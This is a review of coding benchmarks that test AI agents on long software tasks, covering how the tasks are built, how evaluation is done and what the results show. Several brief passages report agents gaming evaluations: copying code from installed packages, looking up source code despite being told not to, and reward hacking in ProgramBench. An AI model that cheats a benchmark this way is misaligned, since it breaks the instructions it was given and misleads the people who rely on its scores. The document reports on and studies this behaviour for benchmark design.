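Many inserted bugs are useless because no test exercises the code they break. In *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), only 35.0% of the bugs inserted across 25 repositories led to usable tasks. The yield rose to 50.7% when the researchers first ran each project's tests to record which functions each test involved, then limited the edits to those functions and showed the model the relevant tests. Their full run over 77 repositories produced 60,000 tasks from about 140,000 candidates, a far higher rate than any harvesting pipeline achieves.

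The weakness of these tasks is that they tend to be local. When Zhao and colleagues had a model sort the bugs in several datasets into ten types, SWE-smith was heavily skewed towards logic errors, such as a wrong condition. It had few mismatches between parts of a program over an interface or shared state, which are the bugs most likely to require an understanding of the wider system. An inserted bug is also in a finished design, so the agent only has to restore a few lines and never has to decide how the parts should fit together. Unless the builder hides the failing tests, the agent can also run the suite to see roughly where the bug is.

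### Removing features by tracing tests

FeatureBench deletes much more code. Zhou and colleagues spent about three minutes per repository writing installation commands for 24 popular Python projects, and software did nearly everything else:

1. It picks one test file to represent a feature and five others to represent the rest of the project.
2. It runs these tests while recording every function call, which produces a graph of which functions depend on which.
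3. A language model reads the chosen test file and separates the functions under test from mere helpers.
4. Starting from the functions under test, the software follows the graph and deletes what it reaches, sparing anything the other five test files use.
5. It confirms that the feature's tests now fail, that the other tests still pass, and that putting the code back makes everything pass.
6. It writes an instruction from the signatures of the deleted functions (their names, inputs and outputs) and their documentation.

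This produced 3,825 candidate environments, and Zhou and colleagues kept 200 of them as benchmark tasks. Each task had to have more than 100 lines of missing code and at least 10 fail-to-pass tests, among other requirements. The average reference solution has 790 lines across 15.7 files, and the average instruction is 4,818 words long, compared with 195 in SWE-bench.

The late-2025 models did badly. Claude Opus 4.5, run in Anthropic's own harness, solved 11.0% of the tasks, although it had scored 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Its most common error was referring to something that its code had never defined or imported. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model edits files one at a time and loses track of the connections between them, but a forgotten import can also be a simple mistake.

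In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues let models see the tests for a random subset of 30 tasks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 63.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex and from 10.0% to 60.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Evidently both models could write features of this size once they knew exactly what the tests required. Without the tests, they may have lacked a good way to check their work, or the instructions may have left something out. When a senior engineer revised the 30 instructions, GPT-5.1-Codex solved one more task and Gemini 3 Pro solved no more, so the wording was probably not the main obstacle. Because the engineer revised only the instructions, this result doesn't show how often the tests themselves were wrong.

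FeatureBench is a weaker test of system-level reasoning than the line counts suggest, for two reasons. The software that creates the tasks keeps any function that the other test files use, so it tends to remove features that are easy to separate from the rest of the project, while the hardest features to add are often closely tied to other code. The instruction also gives the agent the signature and location of each main function, which reveals much of the design.

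An agent could also install the finished package and copy the missing code, because all 24 projects are public packages and the agents have internet access. The instructions forbid this, and software searches the logs for commands that open installed packages, but this search can miss an agent that reads the files another way.

### The size of the tasks

The table compares the size of the reference solutions. The average for the first SWE-rebench comes from Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*.

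| Dataset | Source of tasks | Lines changed | Files changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Pull requests | 32.8 (mean) | 1.7 (mean) |
| SWE-rebench | Pull requests | 142 (mean) | 15 at most |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Pull requests | 34 (median) | 3 (median) |
| Scale-SWE | Pull requests | 313 (mean) | 3 (median) |
| FeatureBench | Removed features | 790 (mean) | 15.7 (mean) |

Mean sizes for harvested tasks are misleading because a few very large changes pull them up. Three-quarters of Scale-SWE's tasks change 167 lines or fewer, well below the mean of 313. The typical task in SWE-rebench V2 has a model-assigned difficulty of "medium", which means 15 minutes to an hour of work.

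Harvesting favours short tasks because each task comes from one pull request, and developers usually split a large job across several. The first SWE-rebench also excluded any change to more than 15 files. A builder could keep only the largest tasks, such as the tenth of SWE-rebench V2 (about 3,200 tasks) that change roughly 180 lines or more. But only 12% of the hour-plus tasks passed the review for SWE-bench Verified, and at that rate a similar review would leave fewer than 400 of these.

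Even the largest of these tasks have a work exposure of 1. FeatureBench's deleted functions call one another, so an agent may well work through them in stages. But the instruction specifies the main signatures in advance, so the agent can write many of the functions in any order. The real dependency depth is therefore probably lower than the call graph implies.

### Joining short tasks into longer ones

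A builder with thousands of short tasks can join them into long ones. SWE-smith does a simple version of this by combining several inserted bugs in one task. If the bugs are unrelated, the combined task is like the hundred renames, with more work exposure but a dependency depth of 1. An agent that fixes 80% of single bugs would fix all five bugs in a set only about 33% of the time.

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) tried to chain together related issues. They pooled tasks from six existing datasets, including SWE-Gym and both versions of SWE-rebench, and sorted each project's tasks by date. They then linked tasks whose reference solutions changed some of the same files, functions or classes and still worked when applied in order. They dropped chains of only two issues and chains made up mostly of issues too hard for a strong model. This left 100 chains containing 304 issues,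 so at least 96 of the chains have exactly three issues.

The team tested seven models on these chains in two ways. In isolated evaluation, the agent starts each issue from code that contains the correct earlier fixes. In continuous evaluation, it starts from the code left by its own earlier work. Average success per issue fell from 58.9% in isolated evaluation to 36.5% in continuous evaluation, with a drop for every model in every configuration. Letting the agent keep its conversation from one issue to the next raised the continuous average only to 36.9%.

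The share of chains that agents fully completed fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%, so most of the additional failures must have come in chains that the agents would not have finished anyway. This would happen if one bad fix made the later issues harder.

Two cases show how this can happen. In a chain from Amaranth, a hardware-design toolkit, the agent rewrote three files that the fix did not require. A later issue involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. In a chain from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the developers had changed five files to resolve an issue, but the agent changed only the two that the issue named. A test for a later issue then failed, even though the agent had made the right edit for that issue. The Amaranth failure is clearly the agent's fault. The MONAI failure is harder to blame on the agent, because the test relied on supporting changes in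 files that the issue did not name. Single-issue benchmarks have similar hidden requirements, but here they cause a failure one task later.

Shared code doesn't prove that one fix depends on another. Two fixes can touch the same file and work equally well in either order, so a chain of three issues may have a dependency depth anywhere from 1 to 3. Getting reliably deeper tasks requires stretches of a project's history in which later work needed earlier work. DeepCommit, the pipeline behind SWE-Milestone, tries to reconstruct these stretches.

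## Reconstructing long task sequences from a project's history

A project's version history records what changed and when, but not which changes depended on others. To turn it into a chain of dependent tasks, a benchmark builder first has to decide how much of the history counts as one task, and then work out the dependencies.

### Choosing the unit

A benchmark builder can divide a project's history into commits, issues, milestones or releases. A commit is a single saved change. An issue here means the pull request that resolved it, which is often about the same size as a commit because many projects squash each pull request into one. A milestone is a group of commits that together deliver one coherent, testable piece of functionality. A release is a version the maintainers publish.

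The table below lists one benchmark for each unit. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-Chain-Evo, a set of coding chains in which every step is one commit. *SWE-EVO* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses whole releases.

| Unit | Benchmark | Lines changed | Files changed | What the unit loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | SWE-Chain-Evo | 53 (median) | 2.7 (mean) | The purpose that several commits share |
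| Issue | SWE-bench | 32.8 (mean) | 1.7 (mean) | Jobs that developers split over several pull requests |
| Milestone | SWE-Milestone | 570 (mean) | 27.4 (mean) | The order in which the work really happened |
| Release | SWE-EVO | 610.5 (mean) | 20.9 (mean) | The dependencies between changes inside the release |

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng et al.) argues that commits are too uneven, because many only fix typos while a few contain most of the development work. Ordering commits by date also implies dependencies between unrelated changes. The paper considers releases too coarse. *SWE-Chain* (2026), which describes another release-based benchmark, objects instead that milestone boundaries don't match actual releases.

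A milestone in SWE-Milestone is nearly as large as a release in SWE-EVO, where the median task combines only six pull requests. SWE-Milestone takes longer stretches between versions and divides each into 9 to 23 milestones. The main difference is that only SWE-Milestone had to work out the dependencies within each stretch.

### Release-sized tasks in SWE-EVO

Pham and colleagues built SWE-EVO from existing SWE-bench and SWE-Gym tasks whose starting snapshot was exactly a published version of the project. They replaced each task's issue text with the release notes for the next version and used the full diff between the two versions as the reference solution. After they removed candidates that crashed or had no fail-to-pass test, 48 tasks from seven Python projects remained, 26 of them from the data-versioning tool DVC.

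The tasks average 81 fail-to-pass tests, but a few very large test suites raise that number. About a fifth of the tasks have only one such test, which is thin coverage for a whole release.

GPT-5 was the best of the models that the team tested in late 2025. Given the release notes and the text of the issues and pull requests they mentioned, it solved 10 of the 48 tasks (20.8%) in the SWE-agent harness and 9 (18.75%) in OpenHands, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified. With the release notes alone, it solved 16.7% and 14.6%, respectively. Because there are so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval around the best result runs from about 12% to 34%.

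About 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and harness. Those tasks combined 14.8 pull requests on average, compared with 1.7 for the tasks that agents solved most often. This pattern could arise even if agents have no special difficulty with long work. An agent with a 65% chance of getting each change right would get six independent changes all right only about 7.5% of the time.

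The instructions may also explain part of the low scores. A language model that reviewed GPT-5's failed runs attributed more than 60% of the failures to misreading or ignoring the release notes. But maintainers write release notes for users of the finished version, who don't need enough detail to build it. SWE-Chain tested this on 12 successive upgrades to pytest, a testing tool. With the release notes and the raw text of related issues and pull requests, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 44.5% of the tests for new behaviour. With a cleaned-up problem statement and a list of expectations and constraints, it passed 66.1% and broke far fewer existing tests.

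### How DeepCommit finds milestones

Deng and colleagues used DeepCommit to build SWE-Milestone, which they earlier called *EvoClaw*. An invented example makes the pipeline's steps easier to follow. Suppose that a library for downloading web pages gained four things between two releases:

- **A, settings:** a single settings object replaces options scattered through the code.
- **B, logging:** the library writes its log in a new format.
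- **C, retries:** the library retries failed downloads, up to a limit stored in the settings object.
- **D, failure report:** the library lists the downloads that failed after every retry, and writes the list to the new log.

C needs A, and D needs both B and C, while A and B are independent. The work exposure is therefore 4 and the dependency depth is 3. In the real history, though, the commits for all four would be mixed together, along with typo fixes and documentation.

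DeepCommit first collects the commits on the project's main branch between the two releases. A language model proposes which folders contain the product's own code, a person checks the proposal, and DeepCommit drops commits that change nothing in those folders. It then extracts three signals. Line history shows which earlier commit last changed each line, so if a retries commit edits a line that a settings commit wrote, DeepCommit links the two. Symbol changes show which functions and classes each commit added or altered. Co-change statistics show which files tend to change together.

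An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 then picks seed commits that each begin a distinct piece of development. It looks for commits that a lot of later work builds on and rejects hotfixes and cosmetic edits. It usually finds fewer than 20. In the example, the commit that creates the settings object is a good seed because the retries code builds on it.

Next, several agents work in parallel to grow the seeds into milestones by adding commits that touch the same files, fall close together in time or mention the same issue. Two agents may claim the same commit, such as the commit that adds the retry limit to the settings object. A coordinating agent resolves these conflicts so that each commit belongs to exactly one milestone, and it checks that there are no circular dependencies between milestones.

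Most dependencies between milestones come from the line history, which would show that C needs A but not that D needs B, because the failure report calls the new logging function without editing any of its lines. To find such links, an agent looks at symbols, shared files, dates and whether the same person wrote both milestones. It labels a dependency strong if leaving out the earlier milestone would break the build or the tests, and weak if the later milestone would still basically work.

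Finally, DeepCommit evens out milestone sizes. It splits milestones that are more than one standard deviation above the mean size and merges very small ones into their neighbours. If a single squashed commit makes up most of an oversized milestone, an agent divides that commit along feature boundaries. DeepCommit aims to keep the standard deviation of milestone sizes below their mean. The ratio of the two averages 0.96 across the seven projects, but it is above 1 in three of them.

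### Replaying the history

The dependency graph may contain errors, so DeepCommit tests it by rebuilding the project. Starting from the older release, an agent applies the commits in dependency order instead of date order. If the graph lacked the link from A to C, the agent might apply C before A. Git would then report a conflict because the lines that C edits wouldn't exist yet, and the agent would add the missing dependency. The agent also moves misplaced commits to the right milestone and postpones any commit that still won't apply.

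A missing link from B to D would cause no such conflict and would show up only when the tests for the failure report tried to import a logging function that didn't exist yet. The pipeline sends these failures back for the same kind of repair.

Another agent builds a container for each milestone, using the configuration from the project's automated checks. The code must compile, and the test framework must be able to list the tests. The pipeline runs the tests three times and removes any that give inconsistent results.

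In the rebuilt containers, the test framework found 3,563 of the 4,090 tests mentioned in the milestones' commits, which Deng and colleagues report as a test collection rate of 87.1%. This rate measures how much of the original test suite is available for grading, but not whether the milestones or their dependencies are right. The rebuilt versions are otherwise stable, since environment problems affect at most 0.10% of tests, and at most 0.026% go from passing to failing when the pipeline applies the reference solution.

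### From milestones to tasks

The original issues were often too vague or out of date to serve as instructions. An agent therefore reads each milestone's reference solution and drafts requirements, each describing the problem, the behaviour needed and the acceptance criteria. It then adjusts the criteria to match the fail-to-pass tests.

People then review the drafts in several rounds. They first look for requirements that reveal the solution or the tests. They run a strong coding agent on each milestone separately, examine the tests it fails, and add to the draft any convention the agent could not have worked out. They also run an agent through each project's whole sequence to find missing dependencies. A senior expert does the final check.

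The result is 98 graded milestones, with 109 dependencies between them, from seven repositories in five programming languages. Three more milestones are ungraded but stay in the sequence to preserve the state of the code. Deng and colleagues estimate that a typical milestone would take a person one to three days.

Six of the seven projects have far fewer fail-to-pass tests per milestone than the overall average of 17.1. They average between 1.1 and 7.6, while scikit-learn averages 97.2. In Dubbo, a framework for connecting services, a milestone changes 346 lines on average and has about one new test to check them.

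During a continuous run, the agent works on one copy of the project in a single session. In the invented example, it would see A and B first. C would appear as soon as the agent submitted A, even if A failed its tests, so the agent could build retries on a faulty settings object. Scores are above 80% when every milestone starts from correct code, but at most 38% in continuous evaluation.

### ChainSWE's cheaper method

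Jin and colleagues avoided most of this work when they built ChainSWE because their source tasks already had instructions, tests and containers. Two consecutive tasks by date could join a chain if no other commit came between their starting points, or if the second task's reference solution and tests applied cleanly on top of the first task's fix.

After the team discarded chains without overlapping code, a script replayed the rest. It started a fresh container at the first task's snapshot and added each issue's tests and reference solution in turn. The team kept a chain only if every fail-to-pass test passed and no pass-to-pass test broke.

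This produced chains of two to five issues. The team dropped the two-issue chains, partly because most were already inside longer ones. To screen out chains that were too hard, it kept only those where Qwen3.7-Max solved more than half of the issues when the correct fixes for earlier issues were already in place. Of the 100 final chains, 97 have three issues, two have four and one has five.

The method is cheap to run and easy to repeat because no agent has to interpret the project's history. It also keeps the source tasks' original instructions. But the source datasets contain only scattered pieces of each project's history, so Jin and colleagues could not build chains of more than five issues. The chains also include any faulty tests from those datasets.

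A benchmark builder could check whether a later fix depends on an earlier one by leaving out the earlier fix and replaying the later one. If the later fix still applies and its tests still pass, it probably doesn't depend on the earlier one. The same check would work for the dependencies that DeepCommit labels strong, and it needs only computing time.

### What each step starts from

These sequences differ in whether they use isolated or continuous evaluation. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-STEPS, which is built from series of pull requests and allows both. The table compares SWE-STEPS with the other sequences.

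| Benchmark | One step | Steps per sequence | Starting code | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | Milestone | 9–23 | Agent's own, with reference code for comparison | Continuous |
| ChainSWE | Issue | 3–5 | Agent's own, with reference code for comparison | New or continuous |
| SWE-Chain | Release | 10–17 | Agent's own | New at each step |
| SWE-STEPS | Pull request | 3–11 | Agent's own, with reference code for comparison | Continuous |
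| SWE-Chain-Evo | Commit | 5–15 | Reference code | Some agents keep a memory |

SWE-Chain has 155 upgrades in 12 chains, drawn from nine Python packages. The agent starts each upgrade in a new session and continues from its own code for the previous version. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour, and the average over nine combinations of model and harness was 44.8%. These figures count tests passed rather than upgrades completed, so they can't be compared with GPT-5's 21% on SWE-EVO. The main results don't include runs that start from reference code, so it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because the upgrade was difficult or because of its own earlier mistakes.

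SWE-STEPS has 168 tasks drawn from 963 pull requests in six Python projects. In one setting, the agent handles the pull requests one at a time and keeps its code and conversation from one to the next. In another, it receives all the requirements in a single long document. The third setting resets the code before each pull request, as SWE-bench does. Shastry and colleagues found that the resets raised success rates by as much as 20 percentage points.

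The paper describes the sequences as chains of dependent pull requests, but the pull requests were grouped by date. Line history and references to classes showed dependencies in 48.7% of the tasks, and these signals were considered too rare to use as a filter. About half of the sequences therefore have no detected dependency, and their depth may be only 1 even if they contain 11 pull requests.

SWE-Chain-Evo (Xu et al.) discards the agent's work after each step and applies the reference solution instead, so that one failed step does not spoil the later ones. Every agent therefore starts each step from the same code, which makes the results easy to compare. But each step is still evaluated in isolation, because an agent never has to build on its own design. The steps are also loosely connected, since only 29.8% of the later ones change a file that an earlier step changed. And because the 50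 chains overlap, their 493 steps contain only 145 different commits.

Continuous evaluation is therefore the better test of whether an agent can plan for later work. But the later tests come from a project whose developers made different choices than the agent did.

### Dependencies that reflect one implementation

In the invented example, retries depend on settings because the developers stored the retry limit in the settings object. Another team might have stored it in the download function, and then C would not have needed A. Line history doesn't show whether any sensible design would have a dependency or whether it exists only because of where somebody happened to put a line. An agent that stores the limit in the download function could do good work and still fail a later test that checks for it in the settings object.

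Deng and colleagues compared DeepCommit's graph for scikit-learn with one a person drew from the release notes and resolved issues. The person grouped 373 commits into 14 milestones, and DeepCommit grouped 201 of the same commits into 12. On those 201 commits, the two groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.538, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the value expected by chance.

The graphs differ most in how much of the work has to happen in order. The person marked only 2 of 19 dependencies as strong, which suggests most of the work could have been done in parallel. DeepCommit marked 8 of 14 as strong, including every link in a chain of five milestones. If the person was right, the true dependency depth is well below what DeepCommit's graph implies. One person's view of one project isn't enough to tell which graph is better.

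The comparison with a person's grouping does cast doubt on whether DeepCommit's milestones are coherent. The person put 37 of the shared commits into a single group of stability fixes, while DeepCommit spread them over eight milestones. One DeepCommit milestone of 41 commits mixes stability fixes, removal of outdated features, usability improvements and release engineering. These commits are close together in the code and in time, but they don't serve one purpose. Scikit-learn is also the project on which scores fell most in continuous evaluation, so its questionable grouping may affect the headline result.

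DeepCommit left out the other 172 commits because they changed no relevant source code, lacked suitable tests or had few links to other commits. They included 39% of the small independent bug fixes. Excluding them is reasonable in a benchmark meant to test dependent work, but it makes SWE-Milestone less representative of ordinary maintenance.

### Requirements written from the solution

Like SWE-rebench V2's generated instructions, DeepCommit's drafts often revealed parts of the solution. Reviewers revised the requirements for 71% of SWE-Milestone's milestones. Of these revisions, 39% removed implementation details and another 31% removed test details. The first round of corrections changed scores by about 5 percentage points per milestone and the second by at most 2, so the remaining errors probably have a limited effect on rankings.

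The final requirements still specify some of the design. One milestone in go-zero, a framework for web services, upgrades the library that connects to the Redis database. Its requirements name a method called `ProcessHook`, which is fair because the new version of the library needs it. They also include instructions to change what an internal helper function, `startSpan`, returns and to remove the old way of storing start times, which are decisions about how to organise the code. If a hidden test calls `startSpan` directly, the reviewers had to mention it, but then only one design can pass the test.

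The review also helps explain the high isolated scores. Annotators ran a strong agent on separate milestones and kept adding missing information, and after several rounds the best models typically scored 80% to 90%. Continuous evaluation uses the same requirements, so the drop from isolated to continuous scores is still informative. But the requirements may better suit an agent that starts from the reference code than one that has designed its code differently.

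SWE-STEPS reveals more of the design than SWE-Milestone does. Its instructions list the signatures of the functions and classes that the reference solution added, changed or deleted. An agent that gets these signatures for every pull request at once can see most of the developers' plan.

The amount of detail in the requirements can change which model scores highest. GPT-5.4 writes SWE-Chain's requirements by matching each piece of the code diff to an entry in the release notes and describing the behaviour that the matched pieces produce. On the pytest chain, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% with these standard requirements. When the requirements included more concrete details of the interfaces and behaviour, GPT-5.5 rose to 68.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 only to 66.7%. One chain is too little evidence to rank the models, but this result is a good reason to fix the level of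 detail before seeing any scores, and ideally to report scores at two levels.

A model might also do better on requirements written by a model from the same family. The results give little reason to think this effect is large, since Claude Opus 4.7 led on SWE-Chain even though a GPT model wrote the requirements.

### People inside the automated pipeline

People intervene at several stages of DeepCommit, although Deng and colleagues call it automated. Someone checks which folders count as product code. While the main agent builds the containers, experts guide its important decisions, including how much effort to spend on a better test environment. People also review the requirements over several more rounds. SWE-Chain depends on manual work too, since its builders wrote the container instructions for each chain and checked the release notes by hand.

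This limits how far the method can scale. SWE-rebench V2 has 32,079 single tasks, while SWE-Milestone has 98 milestones. DeepCommit also works poorly on stretches of history that change more than about 30,000 lines of source code, because the graphs become too large for the agents to turn into working environments.

Human guidance also makes the output harder to reproduce, because different experts might accept different repairs and produce different graphs. A builder can measure this by having two teams run the pipeline separately on the same project. If the teams disagree about most of the strong dependencies, the benchmark's depth figures are too unreliable to use.

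## Asking agents to rebuild whole programs

A benchmark builder can make a long task from a finished program by hiding its source code, giving the agent a working copy of the program, and asking for a new program that behaves the same way. Unlike DeepCommit, this method doesn't require working out which commits belonged together. The tests also need not depend on where the original developers stored a setting or what they called a function.

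Tests also become much easier to write. For a GitHub issue, someone has to decide what the correct behaviour is, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified and Pro showed that this decision is often wrong. With a finished program, the correct output is whatever the program produces. A test writer can find out how a compression tool should handle a damaged file by damaging a file and running the tool on it. An agent can do this hundreds of times and turn each result into a test.

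### How ProgramBench builds a task

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks from 200 open-source command-line programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of this work in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness. The team capped model fees at $3 for each of the agent's three jobs, or $9 per task.

The agent first builds the reference program by working out how to compile the project, and records the commands. Most of the projects are written in C, C++, Go or Rust, which compile to an executable, a file that runs without the source code.

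The agent next writes tests, and it can read the source, the documentation and any existing tests to do so. It repeatedly measures line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing, and writes more tests to reach the lines it has missed. A single request for a complete test suite produced an average of 28 tests per program, and six requests on separate topics produced 52. With coverage feedback, the median was 750.

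One test for zstd, a compression tool, compresses random bytes and confirms that zstd's integrity check accepts the result. It then changes one byte in the middle of the compressed file and requires the check to fail. A rebuilt zstd could pass this test whatever language or design it used.

A test can run a line of code without checking the result, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests check much. The pipeline therefore flags weak tests, such as those that check only whether the program exited without an error, and the agent rewrites them. The pipeline then discards any test that the real program ever fails or that a dummy program passes. Flagging weak tests cut the share that a dummy could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. It also lowered the scores of four frontier models by 20 to 30 percentage points without changing their order.

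In a sample of 100 programs, the finished tests covered 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. But many of those projects have tests mainly for individual functions. In 12 projects with proper tests of the whole program, the developers' tests covered slightly more of the code, 66.1% compared with 62.2%.

The last step is to remove the source code. Yang and colleagues first had an agent delete it from the container where the program had been built, but the agent kept missing leftover build files that revealed parts of the code. They now copy the executable into a fresh container, along with the usage documentation and any images, audio or other test files that a model could not easily make itself.

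### What the agent may do

The agent can run the original program with any input, but file permissions prevent it from reading the executable and converting it back into code. It doesn't see the tests. It may write the new program in any language and has up to 1,000 steps and six hours.

The agent also has no internet access. When Yang and colleagues allowed access but told agents not to look up the source, a panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21% for Claude Opus 4.6. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating. In one case, they split five to four over whether an agent could read the source of third-party libraries that the original program used. Blocking the internet avoids most of these disagreements, but Snorkel AI (2026), which publishes its own coding benchmark, notes that the ProgramBench team has since reported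 reward hacking even with the internet blocked.

### The first results

The median program has 8,635 lines of code in 50 files, and sizes range from 212 lines to 2.7 million. The largest include the video converter FFmpeg and the interpreter for the PHP language. Yang and colleagues guess that an average task would take a person or a team days, weeks or even months, but they did not time anyone.

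A task counts as resolved only if every test passes. None of the nine models tested resolved any task. The table shows five of the nine.

| Model | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Average share of tests passed | Model calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 51.2% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 52.0% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 48.5% | 475 | $27.09 |
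| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 38.3% | 16 | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 36.6% | 94 | $1.51 |

By 11 May 2026, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting ranked first on the *ProgramBench* (2026) website's leaderboard. It had resolved 0.5% of the tasks, which is one program, and passed at least 95% of the tests on about another 13.5%. Scores for Claude Fable 5 are harder to interpret because Anthropic's safeguards could pass requests to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench, so a score listed under Fable 5's name would come at least partly from the weaker model.

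Many of the runs were short, even though the tasks are long. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task and typically wrote nearly all its code in one step. Across all nine models, agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the limits did not hold the models back, but a run that ends after 17 commands does not show what the agent could do in six hours. Some of the failures may come from stopping too early rather than from losing track of a large program.

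The correlation between the number of steps and the score was only 0.27. This is weak evidence that longer runs don't help, because agents may take more steps on harder programs, which would hide any benefit.

Yang and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the originals, using only solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests. The agents wrote a median of 1,173 lines in 3 files, where the original developers had written 3,068 lines in 15 files. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of poor architectural decisions. But the agents' code may be shorter partly because it lacks some features. The agents' programs also only have to pass the tests, so the task doesn't reward the modular design that the original developers used partly so that other people could maintain their code for years.

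### Can an agent discover everything the tests check?

Yang and colleagues argue that every ProgramBench task is solvable, because an agent can run the same command as any hidden test and see the correct output. They also report that an audit of all 200 tasks found no tests of undocumented commands or options.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on LessWrong, gives a counterexample. The tests for seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences, use two commands, `hrum` and `kfreq`, that the agent's documentation never mentions. An agent could run these commands if it knew their names, but it has no good way to guess them. Coverage feedback probably makes such cases more common, because it leads a test writer who can read the source to target every line that has not yet run, including lines that implement undocumented commands. Failing one such test stops an agent from resolving the task,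 although it hardly changes the share of tests passed.

A commenter on the post also pointed out that 79 of one program's tests, about 10% of the total, were labelled as having failed on the reference program. ProgramBench ignores these tests when scoring, so they don't directly affect scores. But they show that the test-writing agent made a fair number of mistakes or recorded unstable behaviour, and the filter catches only the mistakes that make the reference program fail.

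John Yang, one of ProgramBench's creators, points out in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks 2* that people also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. Models have since solved most of SWE-bench Verified, so low early scores don't prove that a benchmark is broken. But Verified also turned out to have many faulty tasks, so a benchmark can have plenty of solvable tasks and still include a good number of impossible ones.

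### What ProgramBench Vetted changed

Vetto, a developer of such tasks, audited ProgramBench and then built 50 tasks of its own. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes changes aimed at four kinds of fault:

- **Duplicate tests.** If thirty tests check slightly different parts of the same help message, an agent can earn thirty passes for copying one piece of text. Vetto has five models explore each program in up to 15 separate attempts, then removes tests that repeat or are covered by others.
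- **Environment faults.** Agents check that the reference program builds and runs properly, and search the container for leftover files that reveal the source.
- **Unfair tests.** Agents review the tests for quality, and people decide the ambiguous cases.
- **Exploitable tests.** Other agents deliberately try to earn a high score without rebuilding the program.

When a reviewing agent finds a fault that looks repairable, another agent tries to fix it and sends the task back for the same check. After a set number of failed repairs, a person takes over and can fix the task, reject it or give the repairing agent instructions. This process needs more human work than the original pipeline, which may be why there are 50 tasks rather than 200.

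Vetto tested models on its tasks with the same harness settings as ProgramBench. But the two sets also contain different programs, so we can't tell how much the repairs matter by comparing a model's scores on them. A cleaner experiment would be to regrade the programs that agents have already written for ProgramBench, using repaired tests.

### MirrorCode's smaller, more expensive tasks

Epoch AI and METR announced MirrorCode in April 2026 and released it in full that June. It has only 25 programs, chosen for being feasible to rebuild. They range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and bioinformatics tools.

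As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but has no access to the source code or the internet. The main difference is that it also sees most of the tests, which it can run at any time with a tool. Epoch AI holds back about 34% of the tests on average, so that an agent cannot pass by storing the right answer to each visible test. To solve a task, the agent's program must exactly match the original's output, including error messages, on every test.

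The budgets are also far larger. Epoch AI's leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days for each attempt, and the harness summarises older material when the agent's context window fills up. In the original experiments, which had no time limit, one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page gives the example of gotree, a program for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed only a rare case involving date labels, so under MirrorCode's rule it still counted as unsolved.

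According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

The same model scored 56% on MirrorCode and zero on ProgramBench. MirrorCode's programs are more carefully chosen, its budgets are bigger, and its agents can see from the visible tests that they haven't finished. A ProgramBench agent has to invent its own checks and decide when it has tried enough of them. Nobody has varied these three differences one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most. The visible tests are a good candidate, since models also did far better on FeatureBench when they could see the tests.

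### Rebuilding libraries from a skeleton or a description

In older benchmarks, the agent builds a whole library, a collection of functions for other programs to use. According to Yang and colleagues, Commit0 deletes the contents of every function and class in 54 Python libraries, and the agent has to write them again. For each of its 104 Python libraries, *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gives the agent no starting files, only a written description that averages about 18,800 tokens. Almost a third of these libraries have at least 4,000 lines of code.

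| Benchmark | Programs | What the agent gets | Who decides the structure | How it is graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 54 Python libraries | Code with the function bodies deleted | The original developers | Share of the library's own tests passed |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 Python libraries | A requirements document | Largely the document | The library's own tests |
| ProgramBench | 200 command-line programs | The executable and its documentation | The agent | Every hidden test must pass |
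| MirrorCode | 25 command-line programs | The executable, its documentation and about two-thirds of the tests | The agent | Exact output on every test, visible or hidden |

The benchmarks give agents different materials mostly because they grade the programs differently. A library's own tests call its functions by name, so a benchmark that uses them has to give the agent those names, which reveal much of the design. Tests of a command-line program only run commands that a user would type, so ProgramBench and MirrorCode can leave the whole internal structure to the agent. However, they can't use software that has no command line, and ProgramBench also had to leave out programs that need the internet, such as a Wikipedia reader.

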